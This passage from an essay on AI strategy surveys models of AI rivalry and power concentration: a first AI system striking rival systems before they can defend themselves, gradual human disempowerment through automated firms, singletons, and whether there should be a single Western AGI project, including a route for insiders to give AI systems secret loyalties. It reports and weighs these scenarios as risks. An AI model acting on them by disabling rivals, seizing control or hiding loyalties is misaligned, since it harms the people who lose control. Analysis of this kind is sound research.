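In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model that struggle. They assume that the first powerful AI system wants to disable its rivals before they can interfere with its plans, and that the second wants to defend itself. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: how long the first system needs to prepare an attack (AT), how long the second needs to prepare a defence (DT), and how far the second lags behind the first (LT). Only one system survives if

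AT < LT + DT

The time that a system needs to become powerful in the first place drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both. The next table uses two sets of figures from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, read as days after the first system becomes able to act:

| Lag | Time to prepare defence | Defence ready | Attack ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | Day 63 | Day 6 | One survivor |
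| 15 | 3 | Day 18 | Day 30 | Several survivors |

The attack comes 57 days before the defence is ready in the first case and 12 days after it is ready in the second. Nobody knows the true figures, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat each figure as an average with some random variation. With the modest variation they choose, the chance of a single survivor is almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

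They tentatively expect the conditions for a single survivor to hold. Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the one the attacker found. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to defence.

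The first system might also decide not to attack. It may not know that it is first, and preparing an attack could leave it undefended against a rival that is ahead. It would also have to defeat every rival, and with an independent 90% chance against each of five, it has only a 59% chance of beating them all. A severe punishment for failed attacks would deter it further.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several survivors, so they look for ways to lengthen attacks, speed up defences and shorten the lag. But with a shorter lag, developers have more reason to race and less time to stop and test a dangerous system. The model also doesn't cover what happens after several systems survive, which could include the bargaining and threats that Clifton describes.

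### Losing control without a war

Competition could push people aside even if no AI system attacked anyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch describes a scenario in which rival software companies sell AI assistants for managers. The assistants give such good advice that managers let them make most decisions, and firms that refuse fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing then start trading mainly with one another. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that consumers are worse off. By the time people realise the firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't,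 such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the story, so that in one version companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives it. If one firm slows down or one AI system is fixed, another takes its place. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on the rules of competition as well as on aligning each system.

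Critics replied that the AI managers in this story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. A manager that really served its shareholders would warn them of the danger and make sure they had food and water, which would take a tiny share of such a rich economy's output. Critch answered that boards would tell their AI managers to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a firm down. Every board might wish that all firms would slow down, but a firm that did so alone would fall behind. Critch's account is convincing on how owners could give up control, but it explains less well why they would fail to reach an agreement once their survival was at stake, especially with very capable AI systems to help them negotiate. The danger is that they might agree only after they had lost the power to enforce anything.

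Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader version of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry ideas forward. If AI takes over those roles, the systems will no longer need people, and people's ability to steer them will weaken.

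Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence over what firms make. Governments that tax their citizens need those citizens to be productive, and governments that rely on soldiers and police need people who are willing to obey. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with AI systems to keep order, might hardly need its citizens.

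Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on it just as it stops depending on them. They also stress that people might not notice for a long time, because they could be getting richer while their share of economic and political power shrank. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

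*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, since mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt AI development well before that loss was complete. But an interruption would help only if people used it to secure their influence.

Centralising would remove only one of the two causes at work. Competition forces firms and states to hand over decisions, and a single actor with no rivals would be free of that pressure. But a single government with an AI workforce and an AI police force would need its citizens just as little as many competing governments would.

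### The case for putting one actor in charge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. Its appeal is that it could make choices that rivals can't make separately.

Suppose two developers are close to building a very powerful system. If they rush, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Another six months of testing would lower this to 2%. But if only one of them tests, it loses the race and the world still faces the 10% risk from the other. So both rush, even though both would prefer the 2% risk. A single decision-maker, with no rival to race, could run the tests.

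The same reasoning applies to most of the dangers above. A singleton has no rival to threaten, no reason to strike first and no need to hand over decisions to keep up. It could also enforce safety rules on everyone. This is the centralisers' best argument if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, because then it isn't enough for 49 developers out of 50 to obey the rules. When power is dispersed, there is no good way to stop the fiftieth unless the others can act together against it, and developers who can do that are well on the way to having a common authority.

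However, these benefits come only once the singleton exists. Rivals that saw one coming would, like B in the earlier example, have a strong reason to attack before it was too late. A singleton formed by agreement would avoid this, but actors that trusted one another enough to create it might have been able to agree on safety rules without it. A singleton would also raise the worries about domination and permanent mistakes that lead others to want power dispersed.

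### One project is not one AI system

Most practical proposals are much more modest than a singleton. They would merge the leading developers of one country or group of allies into a single project. People sometimes treat this as the same thing as building a single AI system, but the two can come apart:

| What there is only one of | What there could still be many of | Rivalry that would remain |
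|---|---|---|
| AI system | Users and owners with different interests | Disputes over what the system should do |
| Development project | AI systems, customers and foreign projects | Races between countries and between teams |
| Highest authority (a singleton) | AI systems, companies and national governments | Whatever competition the authority allows |

A single project would reduce competition between developers without necessarily creating one all-powerful machine. But running many agents inside the project would not spread power, just as a retailer does not spread power by running a thousand agents.

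Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares having one project with having several on three main issues.

A single Western AI project could reduce racing because it would have no Western competitors. But the gain might be small, because governments can regulate competing companies and because competition sometimes improves safety. Companies examine one another's products, publish safety research to look responsible and try to attract customers who want reliable systems. Teams inside a single project might also race one another.

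The effect on the rivalry with China is harder to judge. If the United States pooled its computing power, its lead might grow, say from six months to twelve, and it could then pause for up to a year to work on safety without being overtaken. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, which could bring the lead back to six months. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had set it up to beat China, they would find it awkward to pause when a pause mattered most.

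The second issue is security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government help to protect them. It would also be a more tempting target, and a large enough one might have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks a single project's models would be harder to steal but would attract more determined thieves, and it doesn't know which effect would be larger.

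The note is more definite about the third issue, power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. All of this would make it easier for a small group to seize control, for example by giving the AI systems secret loyalties that no independent expert would be in a position to find.

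Forethought considers the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because centralising would concentrate power. The note gives no probabilities, so readers who fear a race more than a coup could accept nearly all of its analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. The analysis covers only Western projects. A worldwide project could also end the race with China, but no outside power would remain to restrain it.

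Both options rely heavily on government. The argument for several projects assumes that a government can stop competing companies from cutting corners, and the argument for a single project assumes that somebody can stop it from abusing its power. The second task looks harder. Regulators can compare several companies and turn to the others if one refuses to cooperate, but a government that depends on a single project for its security can hardly threaten to close it.

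### Middle positions

Forethought would rather improve both kinds of arrangement than push for one of them. One option is to keep several projects and hold them all to the same testing and security rules. In the example of the two developers, a regulator could require both to spend the extra six months, which would bring the risk down to 2% without merging them. For this to work, the regulator has to know what the companies are building and be able to stop a release. Foreign developers also have to face similar rules, or be far enough behind that six months doesn't matter.

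Another possibility is a single, restricted project that trains the most powerful models, while many competing companies adapt them and sell access. The law could bar the project from political lobbying or investing in media companies, and require it to disclose what its systems can do. These limits would be easier to reverse than real competition, because the project would not need to obey them to survive. Forethought has not seen a plan that looks nearly strong enough. A better plan would probably have to leave outsiders in control of something the project needs, such as its chips or electricity, so that they could stop it without its cooperation.

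A third approach is to centralise control over a few extreme dangers and leave power dispersed everywhere else. Nuclear weapons are the clearest candidate, and Hammond and colleagues note that the United States has already introduced legislation to require human oversight of decisions about their use. In another of Critch's stories, officials have public instructions to retaliate whenever a warning system reports an attack, and a malfunction leads them to start the same war that the machine would have started. A useful rule would therefore have to give people enough time and authority to question the warning, as well as requiring that a person make the final decision.

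This approach works only if inspectors can define and detect the dangers and rivals are willing to let them look. One precedent is the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let one another fly over their territory and observe their military activities. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove facts about how it trained a model without revealing its data. Inspection can also cause trouble because, as Clifton points out, a threat works better when the other side can see that it is real. The inspecting body would need a narrow mandate that it couldn't widen alone, and it would be safer if it had no powerful AI project of its own. Otherwise, an authority created to handle a few dangers could gradually become the central actor that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

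Central limits would do little about gradual disempowerment, because it involves no single dangerous act that an inspector could forbid. Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, for instance through agreements that all firms will keep the same human checks, so that no firm loses business by keeping them. People would also need a source of income and influence that doesn't depend on their work. Shares in AI companies might leave them less dependent on the state than benefits it can withdraw would. But property rights depend on courts and police, and a state that could run both without its citizens would have less reason to respect what they own.
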